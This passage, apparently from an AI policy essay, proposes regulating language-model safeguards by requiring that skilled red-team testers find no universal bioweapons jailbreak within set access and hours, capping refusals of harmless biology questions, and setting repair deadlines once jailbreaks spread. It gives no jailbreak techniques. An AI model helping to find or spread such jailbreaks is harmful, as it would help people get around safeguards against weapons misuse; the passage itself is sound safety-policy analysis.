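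A regulator could write a similar rule for language models. It might require that a panel of skilled testers, given a set level of access and number of hours, find no universal jailbreak for biological weapons, and that the safeguard block no more than a set share of harmless questions from biologists. The effort needed to break a safeguard can already be expressed in hours, as UK AISI does, or in estimated dollars, as FAR.AI does. The required effort would have to rise as attackers improve, and keeping the test material secret would make it harder for developers to tailor safeguards to the test.

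The comparison with medicine bottles has the same weakness as the one with safes, because people can copy a universal jailbreak. A rule for models would therefore also need to set a deadline for repairs and require developers who miss it to restrict access to the affected abilities.
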